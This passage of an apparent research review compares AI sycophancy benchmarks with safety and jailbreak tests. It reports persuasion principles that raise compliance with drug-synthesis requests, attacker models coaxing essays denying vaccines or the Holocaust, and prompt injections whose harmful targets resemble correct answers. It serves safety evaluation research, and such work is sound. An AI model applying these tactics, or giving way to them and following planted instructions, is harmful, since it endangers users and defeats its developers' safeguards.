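Four models are too few to prove much, even if two tests rank them identically. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated tests would give the same order about 4% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because some of the ranks depend on tiny differences. After 25 turns of pressure on stereotypes, Claude and GPT-5.6 differ by one collapse. The results clearly separate only two groups, with Gemini and DeepSeek collapsing more often than Claude and GPT-5.6. Two unrelated tests would pick the same two models as the more susceptible pair one time in six.

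Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, which might affect its own ranking. A human annotator checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88.

The models' rates change much more between false assumptions and stereotypes than their ranking does. GPT-5.6 collapsed on 65% of the false assumptions and 20% of the stereotypes, a ratio of about three to one, while Gemini's ratio was about three to two. No single formula converts one rate to the other, even for these four models. The rates also depend on the attacker. When Tang and colleagues used a weaker attacking model, DeepSeek's rate on false assumptions fell from 92% to 75%, almost the same as Claude's rate against the stronger attacker.

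Tang and colleagues also tested two chat versions of Olmo, a small open model, with a shorter memory of the conversation. The ordinary version collapsed on 90% of the false assumptions and the reasoning version on 88%, too close to separate them. On stereotypes, the ordinary version collapsed 44% of the time and the reasoning version 62%. The factual test did not predict that difference, partly because both models' rates on it were already close to 100%.

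SPINE suggests that models resist stereotypes better because developers train them not to endorse stereotypes but don't similarly train them to maintain a fact against a persistent user. This is plausible and fits the idea of a separate barrier for safety topics. But the gap also depends on what counts as giving way. On SYCON-Bench, with the same kinds of questions, the 11 chat models lasted until turn 2.4 on average for false assumptions and only turn 1.7 for stereotypes, the opposite of the SPINE result. In SYCON-Bench, a model fails if it quietly accepts the stereotype instead of challenging it, whereas in SPINE it fails only if it affirms the stereotype outright.

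A reply may avoid stating a stereotype but still advise the user to treat people as if it were true. Tang and colleagues record such advice separately and don't count it as a collapse, though they note that it may do more harm than stating the stereotype. So an evaluator can't use the collapse rates to measure harmful help.

### Medical questions and clinical requests

Medicine is closer to the dangers that concern evaluators, because a wrong answer can injure someone. Huang and colleagues give each model a robustness score of 100 minus their version of the flip rate. Across their six models, the Pearson correlation between robustness scores is about 0.92 for general knowledge and medicine, and about 0.59 for general knowledge and judgments about hateful language.

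The second figure hides some large reversals. Qwen 2.5-72B scored 60.7 on general knowledge but 19.6 on hateful language, while Mistral 7B scored 8.9 and 45.5 respectively. An evaluator who ranked these two models by general knowledge would get their order on hateful language wrong. With only six models, neither correlation is precise. Still, the pattern would make sense if medical questions are mostly another test of facts, while judgments about hateful language also depend on how each developer trained its model to treat the subject.

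*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to compliance. In a simulated emergency department, 19 models each played a doctor instructed to follow clinical guidelines. Another model played a patient who spent ten exchanges demanding treatment that the guidelines advised against. The models gave in to 44.0% of requests for a CT scan for a headache, 37.9% of requests for antibiotics for a viral infection and 27.2% of requests for opioids for back pain.

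The averages fall as the harm becomes more obvious, as we would expect if models have a higher barrier for more dangerous requests. But the differences between models are far greater than the differences between requests. Some models never gave in, while the highest rate was 100%. A model that never gave in across all 75 conversations never did so on any of the three requests, so at the extremes a model's result on scans does indicate its result on opioids. Seven models gave in less than 10% of the time overall, or in at most 7 of the 75 conversations. Each request accounted for 25 conversations, so even if all of one such model's failures were on the same request, its rate for that request would be at most 28%.

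For the models in between, similar overall rates could come from quite different combinations of requests. Peng and colleagues also could not consistently predict a model's overall rate from its size, age or scores on ordinary medical tests, which is some evidence that capability does not fully explain the rates. Still, all three requests are for real medical care with known risks, and the study has no harmless request to compare them with.

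### The correlations in the Gemini audit

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) collected 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini to prompts in seven categories, including flawed logic, requests for praise and proposals for unethical acts. A Gemini model scored every response for sycophancy, untruthfulness and compliance. Compliance had a rank correlation of 0.36 with sycophancy and 0.32 with untruthfulness. The correlation with sycophancy may not be direct evidence that susceptibility to harmless manipulation predicts susceptibility to dangerous manipulation.

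Both figures compare scores that the same judge gave to the same response. The more flattering or less truthful responses also tended to be more compliant. The figures don't compare models or categories, so they don't show whether a Gemini model that accepts more flawed logic than other Gemini models also helps with more unethical proposals.

The figures could arise even if all eight models were identical. The responses come from three conditions, one without special instructions and two with instructions that discourage the model from simply agreeing. If the instructions lower all three scores, pooling the conditions creates a correlation between the scores.

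Keough also ranks the categories by how sycophantic the responses were without special instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column below gives the share of responses that the judge did not classify as refusing or challenging the user.

| Category | Mean sycophancy score | Not refused or challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Demands for praise | 3.27 | 42.5% |
| Approval of lifestyle choices | 2.32 | 3.3% |
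| Flawed logic | 2.29 | 8.2% |
| False claims backed by authority | 1.98 | 13.9% |
| False assumptions about the world | 1.94 | 6.1% |
| Approval of past misconduct | 1.81 | 0% |
| Help with unethical proposals | 1.72 | 15.1% |

Gemini handles unethical proposals best of all the categories by the sycophancy score, but second worst by the refusal verdict, after demands for praise. The two measures can differ because a model can help with an unethical plan without flattering anyone, or flatter a user at length while refusing. The refusal verdict, in the last column, would matter more to someone worried about dangerous help, at least for unethical proposals. It means little for several other categories because requests such as one for approval of a lifestyle choice give the model nothing harmful to refuse.

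The sycophancy scores warrant some caution, because the judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with human ratings on the 73 responses that people also scored. That check was small, and the raters were Keough and people close to him. It was also unusually difficult, because he had chosen responses on which the judge's own votes disagreed.

### The same questions under different pressure

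When two tests rank models differently, an evaluator should know how much the order changes with the pressure alone before attributing the difference to the target. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) provides an example with PPT-Bench, a set of 90 questions in five domains: factual, ethical, safety-critical, social norms and the model's description of itself. The pressure comes from philosophical arguments, such as the claim that nothing can be certain or that the model has no lasting self that earlier commitments could bind. The safety-critical questions concern commitments such as avoiding harm, but the model is never asked to do anything harmful.

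After a single message, the share of questions on which a model at least partly gave way ranged from 23.3% for Nemotron 3 Super, a large model from Nvidia, to 86.7% for Ministral 8B. Nemotron was the most resistant overall and did especially well on the safety-critical questions. Ministral, Qwen, Llama and Mistral Small gave way across the domains rather than mainly in one. This pattern is consistent with a general tendency to give way, but the evidence is thin because there are only 16 safety-critical questions and each model answered each of them once. With so few answers, a rate of 50% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

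For four of the models, Au and Noronha added reworded versions of the questions and a longer exchange with a second philosophical argument.

| Model | Gave way after one message | Gave way in the longer exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 23.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 33.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 66.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 68.2% | 50.0% |

Nemotron falls from first to third and Mistral rises from third to first, although the questions cover the same positions. Some of this may be because the researchers processed the answers from Nemotron and Qwen with one set-up and those from the other two models with an earlier one. But if a model's rank can depend this much on the form of the pressure, a harmless test that uses one kind of pressure may fail to predict the results of a dangerous test that uses another, even if the harmfulness of the target makes no difference.

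### When a model or its instructions change

Comparing versions of a model gives a first indication of whether resistance on exam questions and resistance on safety questions change together. DuET-PD tests an older and a newer version of three open models, and all three newer versions did worse on both kinds of question. From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, for example, the flip rate rose from 67.75% to 89.70% on exam questions and from 44.08% to 75.06% on safety questions. The changes from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 were smaller but in the same direction.

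SYCON-Bench found the opposite when comparing base models with their chat versions. In all three sizes of Qwen 2.5, the chat version was better at correcting false assumptions but worse at challenging stereotypes. At the smallest size, the chat version failed later on false assumptions (at turn 1.93 on average, up from 1.65) but earlier on stereotypes (0.72, down from 1.33). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Hong and colleagues had to show the base models sample conversations to make them behave like assistants, and some of these showed how to resist the user. Even so, a developer who tested only false assumptions would have seen an improvement at all three sizes.

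The Gemini versions changed unevenly too. From generation 2.0 to 2.5, the share of responses that refused or challenged the user fell from 90.0% to 79.9% for demands for praise and from 95.7% to 93.1% for unethical proposals. It rose slightly, from 97.5% to 98.4%, for false assumptions about the world.

The effects of an instruction are easier to interpret than those of a new version, because the model itself stays the same. Keough gave Gemini a short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement and to challenge false premises. The instruction didn't mention unethical acts, but the share of unethical proposals that Gemini refused or challenged rose from 84.9% to 100%. This is the most encouraging sign that resistance to falsehoods and resistance to harmful requests can improve together, though the instruction may just have made Gemini more inclined to object to everything.

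Hong and colleagues also tried telling models not to be sycophantic. GPT-4o's average turn of failure then rose from 1.23 to 2.97 on stereotypes, but only from 2.92 to 3.31 on false assumptions. Across four different instructions, results on stereotypes varied significantly for all 11 chat models, while results on false assumptions did not vary significantly for any of them. A developer who tested these instructions only on false assumptions would have concluded that it hardly mattered which one they used.

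## Experiments that keep the pressure the same and change the target

Comparisons across models show whether two tests rank models alike, but they can't easily show why a model does better on one test than on the other. A more direct experiment repeats the same procedure on one model and changes only what the manipulator wants. Suppose that, with the same attackers, number of turns and judge, a model writes an essay arguing that the Earth is flat in 24 of 30 conversations and an essay denying the Holocaust in none of 30. The model's general capability and the judge's habits can't explain that gap, because they were the same in both cases.

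The procedure has to stay the same because small changes to it can greatly alter the results. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested 12 alternative wordings of one pressure script on three small models. On average, the models gave way 13 to 29 percentage points less often with the new wordings, depending on the model. If the harmless test used one wording and the dangerous test another, an evaluator could easily mistake a difference caused by the wording for an effect of the target.

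The same wording can put more pressure on a model for one target than for another. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), the same kind of framing made models distort medical claims more but claims about album sales less. Some falsehoods are also easier to argue for than others, so these experiments can't completely separate the effect of how harmful a target is from the effect of how easy it is to argue for.

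### Essays against scientific and historical consensus

Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether one model could get another to write a persuasive essay for a false claim. Claude Opus 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and xAI's Grok 4.20 each served as both attacker and target, making nine pairings. Each pairing had ten conversations on each of six topics, for a total of 90 conversations per topic. The attacker had five turns in each conversation, and its short instructions were always the same except for the claim.

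Essays arguing for creationism or a flat Earth are fairly harmless. Essays that oppose vaccines, claim that races differ in intelligence or deny the Holocaust could do real damage, although none gives practical help with violence. The table shows in how many of 30 conversations each model wrote the essay.

| Essay | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.5-397B | Grok 4.20 | Total of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creationism | 30 | 17 | 6 | 53 |
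| Flat Earth | 24 | 18 | 7 | 49 |
| Climate change denial | 22 | 8 | 1 | 31 |
| Racial differences in intelligence | 8 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Vaccines are unsafe | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Holocaust denial | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The success rate for flat Earth is a very poor predictor of the rate for more serious topics. Attempts to get a flat Earth essay succeeded in 54% of conversations, about five times as often as attempts to get essays on vaccines or race and 49 times as often as attempts involving Holocaust denial.

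The order of the models is more stable, at least on the less grave topics. On the flat Earth, the attackers succeeded against Claude 80% of the time, against Qwen 60% and against Grok 23%. The order is the same on creationism and climate change. On vaccines, Claude is still the most susceptible, but Qwen and Grok tie with one essay each. On race, Claude is again the most susceptible, but Grok wrote three essays and Qwen none. Holocaust denial produced only one success, which is too few to rank three models. The flat Earth test therefore predicted the most susceptible model on two of the three gravest topics, but not the order of the other two models.

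Some of the zeros don't measure the target model's resistance, because the attacking model never applied pressure. Nogueira and colleagues checked the attackers' opening messages and found that Grok always asked for the essay. Claude asked in 83% of its conversations about the Holocaust. Qwen asked in 13 of 30 conversations about race and in none of the 29 about the Holocaust that they classified. But the one successful Holocaust essay came from a conversation in which Qwen was the attacker, so that success is hard to interpret.

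Leaving out Qwen's attacks removes the reversal on race. Claude then wrote the essay in 4 of 20 conversations, and Qwen and Grok in none. On Holocaust denial, the attacker made the request in about 55 of 60 conversations and never succeeded, so we can be 95% confident that the average success rate is below about 5%. But each model faced only about 18 of those attempts, so the upper limit for any one model is about 15%. One of the three could be much easier to manipulate than the others without this experiment showing it.

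The nine pairings support the harmless test somewhat better. All ten essays against vaccines came from pairings in which the flat Earth attack had worked at least half the time. In the other four pairings, all 40 attempts at the vaccine essay failed. Grok was the attacker in three of those four, so their low flat Earth scores mostly reflected a weak attacker. In the fourth, Qwen attacked Grok and obtained the flat Earth essay only twice in ten conversations, but the essay on race three times and the Holocaust essay once. An evaluator who used the flat Earth results to choose pairings for further testing would have skipped this pairing.

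A comparison with an older model is more worrying. Nogueira and colleagues also had Claude attack Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from an earlier generation, and it obtained 95% of the essays across the six topics. If each topic had ten conversations, as in the main experiment, Claude failed only three times in 60, so it must have obtained the Holocaust essay at least seven times in ten. It never obtained that essay from the two newer models, Qwen3.5-397B and another copy of Claude, although it obtained the flat Earth essay from both of them ten times in ten. Someone who tested only the flat Earth essay would not have learned that the older model was far more willing to deny the Holocaust.

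We would expect this if safety training increases resistance on particular topics. The older model had almost no resistance on any of them, while the newer ones had high resistance on the Holocaust and almost none on the flat Earth, at least against a strong attacker. Model size matters much less. When Nogueira and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-397B with a model from the same generation about a hundredth its size, Claude's average success rate rose only from 40% to 48%.

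The essay rates also include some compliance that needed no persuasion. Claude wrote the essay in its first reply in 17% of its conversations as the target model, and the three models together did so in 24% of the conversations about creationism. The judge also counted an essay as a success even if it came with a disclaimer or the model later retracted it. A stricter judge would probably lower the rates most on the harmless topics, where disclaimers were common, and so shrink the gap between harmless and grave topics.

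### Insults and regulated drugs

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) applied the same seven principles of persuasion from social psychology to two requests that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini often refuses. One was to insult the user, and the other was to explain how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. They matched each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone that left out the persuasion, and ran 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations of principle, request and prompt type.

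| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasion | Drug, control | Drug, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

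The seven principles rank similarly for the two requests when we order them by how far each raised compliance above its control. The rank correlation is 0.75, which two unrelated orders of seven would reach about 3% of the time. When we order them by the compliance rate each persuasive prompt achieved, the correlation is only 0.14. The mismatch is clearest for social proof, which was the second most successful prompt for an insult, at 95.8%, and the least successful for the drug, at 17.5%.

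The two rankings differ because compliance already varied widely under the control prompts. For the drug, it ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%, so "liking" had almost no room to raise it. This ceiling doesn't explain why the rises for the insult and the drug agree, because they correlate at 0.71 when each is divided by the largest rise possible, as Bozdag and colleagues do for changes in agreement. The insult results are therefore a reasonable guide to which principle adds the most pressure, but a poor one to which complete prompt will get the drug instructions.

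GPT-4o mini complied less often with the insult request than with the drug request, though the insult might seem the easier of the two. This was true both without persuasion (28.1% against 38.5%) and with it (67.4% against 76.5%). The overall rise from about 33% to 72% combines both requests. When Meincke and colleagues tried three other insults and two other drugs, compliance was about 44 percentage points lower for those insults than for those drugs.

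One reason may be that the drug requests weren't very dangerous. One of the added drugs was naproxen, an ordinary painkiller. The judge checked only whether the model had explained how to make the drug, not whether the instructions would work. The comparison shows how persuasion carries over between two kinds of request that a model may refuse, but it is much weaker evidence about serious harm.

A pilot with GPT-4o, the larger version of the same model, gave a different result. Meincke and colleagues used the same prompts for four insults and three drugs, giving 49 combinations of request and principle. They left out the 22 in which the model always complied without persuasion or never complied at all. The rates below come from their regressions. The GPT-4o mini rates cover only the three added insults and two added drugs, with no combinations left out, so the two rows don't cover exactly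 the same requests.

| Model | Insults, control | Insults, persuasion | Drugs, control | Drugs, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 42% | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 16% | 67% | 69% |

Persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance by about 28 percentage points for both insults and drugs. It raised GPT-4o's by about 15 points for insults but only about 2 for drugs. The two models' rows include different combinations, but this doesn't explain the small rise for drugs. Persuasion could not or did not raise compliance in any of the combinations left out for GPT-4o, and it raised GPT-4o mini's compliance for lidocaine, which that model's row omits, by 38 points. An evaluator who had measured both rises on GPT-4o mini would have had good reason to use the insult request as a proxy for the drug requests, and would then have overestimated persuasion's effect on GPT-4o's drug answers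 many times over. The insult request would also have made GPT-4o look very safe without persuasion, although the model already complied with two thirds of the drug requests in the combinations its row includes.

The larger follow-up, published in *PNAS* in 2026, can't resolve this because it included no harmless request. Meincke and colleagues tested three newer models that reason before answering (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) with requests about six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19.

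They say the insult was an easier request than those in the follow-up, and suggest this partly explains why the rise was smaller in the follow-up than in 2025. Their earlier data make that doubtful, since the insult was the harder of the two requests in that study. The follow-up also used different prompts and counted partial answers, which makes the two rises even harder to compare.

The choice of substances limits what the follow-up shows about the most serious requests. After a pilot, Meincke and colleagues kept only substances that models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain. This avoided floor effects, and persuasion worked for substances with quite different starting rates of compliance. But it also excluded any substance that the models always refused to explain, and a harmless proxy would be most useful for those substances.

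Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that compliance drops sharply when a newer model detects a persuasion tactic. If dangerous requests make a model more alert to tactics than harmless ones do, the same tactic could raise compliance with harmless requests and lower it with dangerous ones.

### False sums and other false claims

We can check whether yielding on a false sum predicts yielding on other harmless targets before asking whether it predicts yielding on dangerous ones. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice exam questions in 13 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once normally and once after a supposed expert had confidently endorsed a wrong option. The follow rate is the share of all questions on which the model chose the endorsed option the second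 time. The table gives this rate for five models and three of the subjects.

| Model | Elementary mathematics | International law | Professional medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 5.0% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 11.7% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 17.5% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 94.2% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 97% | 97.5% | 84% |

GPT-4 followed the expert on 43% of the elementary mathematics questions and 94% of the international law questions. Neither subject is dangerous, so harm can't explain the gap. Ignorance of the law isn't the main explanation either, because Celebi and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered 85% of those questions correctly before the expert spoke. It must therefore have abandoned a correct answer on at least 79% of them.

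GPT-4 gave way less often in mathematics than in medicine, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave way more often in mathematics. A model's result in mathematics can therefore make it look either more or less resistant than it is in medicine. The supposed expert's profession also changed with the subject, so part of the difference may come from the pressure. A model may defer more to a lawyer on law than to a mathematician on simple arithmetic.

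All three subjects rank the five models in the same order. But Celebi and colleagues chose these models to range from very resistant to very susceptible, and almost any test would separate GPT-5 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Among the three best models, the elementary mathematics rates differ by only 9 percentage points.

A larger experiment suggests why sums are so unrepresentative. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to eight recent models with reasoning switched off. After the model's first answer, a user followed a fixed script, pushing a particular answer or opinion for three more turns. The table gives the share of conversations that ended with the model endorsing the user's position, excluding those in which it had done so before any pressure.

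| What the user pushed | Model agreed |
|---|---|
| A false answer to a plain factual question | 1.3% |
| A false answer to a logic puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| An exact figure for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A false answer to a logic puzzle that takes at least four clues to refute | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Yang and colleagues measured how much each factor contributed by removing it from a statistical model that predicts whether a conversation ends in agreement. The full model scored 0.523 on a measure of fit where 0 means no better than always predicting the average rate. Removing the type of question lowered the score by 0.485, removing the identity of the language model lowered it by 0.139, and removing the persuasive tactic lowered it by only 0.009. The tactic also mattered less than the request in the emergency-department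 simulation by Peng and colleagues, where all five tactics succeeded between 35.1% and 39.3% of the time.

The choice of harmless target can move the result from 1.3% to 77.0%, so an evaluator who wants to predict a rate has no single figure for how susceptible a model is to harmless manipulation. Yang and colleagues argue that the result depends mostly on how hard it is for the model to check what the user says and whether its training discourages it from agreeing. A model can easily check a plain fact, but it has no way to check a personal choice, and there is no rule against endorsing one.

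At a rate of 1.3%, failures on plain facts are too rare to distinguish current models well, at least with four turns and a fixed script. Sokol and colleagues did get every model they tested to give way on some very simple propositions, but they used 20 turns and a stricter standard. Harder questions can produce more failures, but they can also measure whether a model is able to solve the problem. On the harder puzzles, models adopted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle themselves, and in only 3.5% when they could. Most of the failures occur when a model follows a confident user on a problem it can't solve. Refusing to help with a weapon doesn't require solving anything, so there is little reason to expect these failures to predict whether a model will refuse.

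When Yang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning, the rates at which the models were manipulated on the harder puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. The simplest explanation is that both models could now work out the answers, although on this test they would appear to have become immune to manipulation.

Contested policies probably resemble dangerous requests more than sums or puzzles do. The model can't settle them by checking a fact, and its training discourages it from taking the user's side. The rate for contested policies was 13.1%, far below the 77.0% for personal choices, which fits the idea that a trained rule acts as a separate barrier. But Yang and colleagues tested no dangerous requests, so it is still a guess that policies would predict responses to them better than sums or puzzles would.

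### General knowledge, medicine and hateful language

Huang and colleagues used the same four kinds of appeal on questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a text is hateful. Only general knowledge is a harmless target, because a wrong judgment about hateful language, for example, can let abuse through. The table shows the share of all questions on which each of the six models abandoned a correct answer within four turns.

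| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hateful language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.0% | 57.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.3% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1% | 71.2% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 54.7% | 87.3% | 92.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.1% | 95.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 95.7% | 98.5% | 95.3% |

All six models gave way more often on medicine, the more harmful target, than on general knowledge, by between 3 and 44 percentage points. The rate on a harmless target can therefore understate the rate on a more harmful one, although the flat Earth rate was an upper limit on the rate for Holocaust denial.

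The most likely reason for the higher medical rates is that the medical answers were harder to check. Huang and colleagues tried to remove doubtful questions by keeping only those that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, but a question that is clear to GPT-4o may not be clear to a much smaller model. They also didn't compare how convincing the false arguments were in each subject, so the medical rates may be higher partly because the arguments were more convincing.

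Models that give way at similar rates on harmless questions can differ widely on harmful ones. The two Qwen models' rates on general knowledge are within 3 points of each other, but on hateful language the larger model gave way on 80.4% of the questions and the smaller on 38.9%.

A small change in procedure can also affect one target much more than another. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment but asked the models to state their confidence along with each answer. GPT-4o mini's rate barely changed on general knowledge, from 16.0% to 17.1%, but rose from 11.8% to 37.6% on hateful language. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 42.1% to 47.1% on general knowledge and from 38.9% to 95.1% on hateful language. A developer who checked the new procedure only on general knowledge would have concluded that asking for confidence did almost no harm.

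## Attack benchmarks with harmless and harmful goals

Prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model reads while doing a task. It succeeds if the model follows those instructions and does something its user never asked for.

Many tests of prompt injection use an obviously irrelevant target, such as printing the word "Hacked", which is harmless and easy for a program to check. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) object that real attackers want something more useful. The targets in their paper, *PIArena*, include phishing links, advertisements and false reports of system failures.

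In the essay experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, the harmless targets were much easier to obtain than the seriously harmful ones. With prompt injection, harmful targets can be easier to obtain, because a model may ignore a harmless instruction that looks out of place but make a harmful change that fits into an otherwise normal answer.

### Targets that resemble the right answer

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) tests this with a benchmark called NTBench. In its example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on notes. The notes give a starting time of 10 a.m. and the organizer's private phone number, which the user wants left out. An attacker could plant an instruction to print "HACKED" instead of the announcement, to change the starting time to 11 a.m. (an incorrect target), or to include the phone number in an otherwise correct announcement (a harmful target).

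For each task, a language model wrote incorrect and harmful targets that kept most of a correct answer. Human experts audited a sample of the targets for language tasks and agreed that 91.3% of the incorrect ones were wrong and 86.7% of the harmful ones were harmful. For comparison, the researchers drew fixed targets at random from PIArena, so these usually had little to do with the task. They tested seven models on 1,399 language tasks from ten datasets, with three planted instructions of each kind per task. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one of the three worked.

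| Model | Fixed target | Incorrect target | Harmful target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Every model did worse on the targets that resembled a correct answer. The rates were 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher for incorrect targets and 1.7 to 17.3 points higher for harmful ones than for fixed targets. Meta-SecAlign, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection, had a rate of only 3.2% on fixed targets but followed at least one harmful instruction on 18.4% of the tasks.

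The fixed targets can also mislead an evaluator who is choosing between models. Attacks with these targets succeeded on about 6 of the 1,399 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 34 for Claude Opus 5, which makes GPT-5.6 look much safer. But attacks with harmful targets succeeded against GPT-5.6 at more than three times the rate they did against Claude.

Across the seven models, the published rates give a rank correlation of 0.61 between fixed and harmful targets. Two unrelated tests would reach a correlation that high about 8% of the time. Much of the agreement comes from DeepSeek, which ranks last in every column, and without it the correlation falls to 0.37. There is also a floor effect, because the other six models all scored below 4% on fixed targets.

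In these results, incorrect targets are a much better guide to how models rank on harmful targets, with a rank correlation of 0.93, or 0.89 without DeepSeek. An incorrect target can be nearly harmless, such as a wrong starting time. The two rankings differ only by swaps between two pairs of neighbouring models. Gong and colleagues emphasize that Gemini did best on incorrect targets and Claude on harmful ones, but the two models are just 0.2 points apart on harmful targets.

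Results with harmless targets don't predict how often harmful ones succeed, though. Incorrect targets succeeded between 1.6 and 4.7 times as often as harmful ones, depending on the model. The ratio was largest for Claude, perhaps because its training makes it more likely to notice harm. Harmful targets succeeded less often than fixed ones in five of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, and all five involved Claude.

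Some of the difference between incorrect and harmful targets may come from how closely the targets resembled the correct answer. Gong and colleagues measured this by how much less likely a model was to write the target than the correct answer. The typical gap was 53% to 74% smaller for incorrect targets than for fixed ones, and 45% to 61% smaller for harmful ones, so the harmful targets resembled the correct answer slightly less than the incorrect ones did. *LocalAlign*, an earlier 2026 paper on training models against prompt injection, reports a similar comparison suggesting that targets close to the legitimate answer are more likely to get past existing defences.

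NTBench doesn't directly compare harmless targets with dangerous ones. A phishing link is one of its fixed targets, even though it is more harmful than a wrong starting time. In its results, models resist irrelevant targets more easily, and a marker word is about as irrelevant as a target can be, so a model that never prints the marker word may seem safer than it is. The harmful targets, such as raising a payment from 50 to 51, are also far less serious than help with a weapon.

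The same problem appears when models act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. On AgentDyn, a set of agent tasks that includes shopping and managing code, fixed targets never succeeded against Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Harmful targets succeeded at 4.1%, 17.2% and 11.8%, respectively, of the points where the agent read a planted instruction. These rates are harder to compare because a fixed target succeeded only if the agent changed the simulated environment, whereas a harmful target only required the agent to make the specified tool call or give the specified answer.

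### One hazard as a guide to another

If a dangerous target is too risky to test, an evaluator might use a less serious violation instead, such as defamation in place of weapons. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether this works. It tested eight open models on 24 requests in each of 11 hazard categories, first stated plainly and then with 11 known jailbreaks. An automated judge decided whether each response was unsafe.

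| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
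| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The highest rate of unsafe responses is 13 times the lowest without an attack, but only about one and a half times the lowest with one. The models responded unsafely to plain requests about defamation three times as often as to plain requests about weapons, but under attack the two rates are within 2 points of each other. The rates without an attack are also a poor guide to the order under attack, with a rank correlation of only about 0.48 between the two.

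Maple and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks disguise a request so that the model no longer recognizes it. Disguise could therefore weaken protection most for the hazards that models refuse most reliably when they recognize them. If this is right, a strong attack could make protection nearly equal across hazards, and a model's susceptibility on a less serious hazard would better predict its susceptibility on a grave one.

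Their choice of requests could also have made the hazards look alike. They kept only requests that at least two of 12 screening models answered unsafely, and favoured those that most of the other models handled safely. This excludes requests that every model refuses, much as Meincke and colleagues excluded substances that models always refused to explain. The most serious requests are probably the most likely to be excluded.

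Errors by the judge could narrow the range further. On responses labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark, where it flagged only 18.65% of all responses under attack. If that share was 10% and the judge still missed 16.4% of unsafe responses, true rates of 5% and 15% would appear as about 14% and 21%. A threefold difference between two hazards would then shrink to about the range in the table.

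The table also combines models that reacted very differently. Jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate by about 21 points on average for the three smaller models, which implies almost no average change for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. One possible reason is that they detected the jailbreak and refused because of it, in which case they might also refuse a harmless request presented in the same way. Maple and colleagues withhold each model's results by hazard, so readers can't tell whether the same models give unsafe responses about both defamation and weapons.

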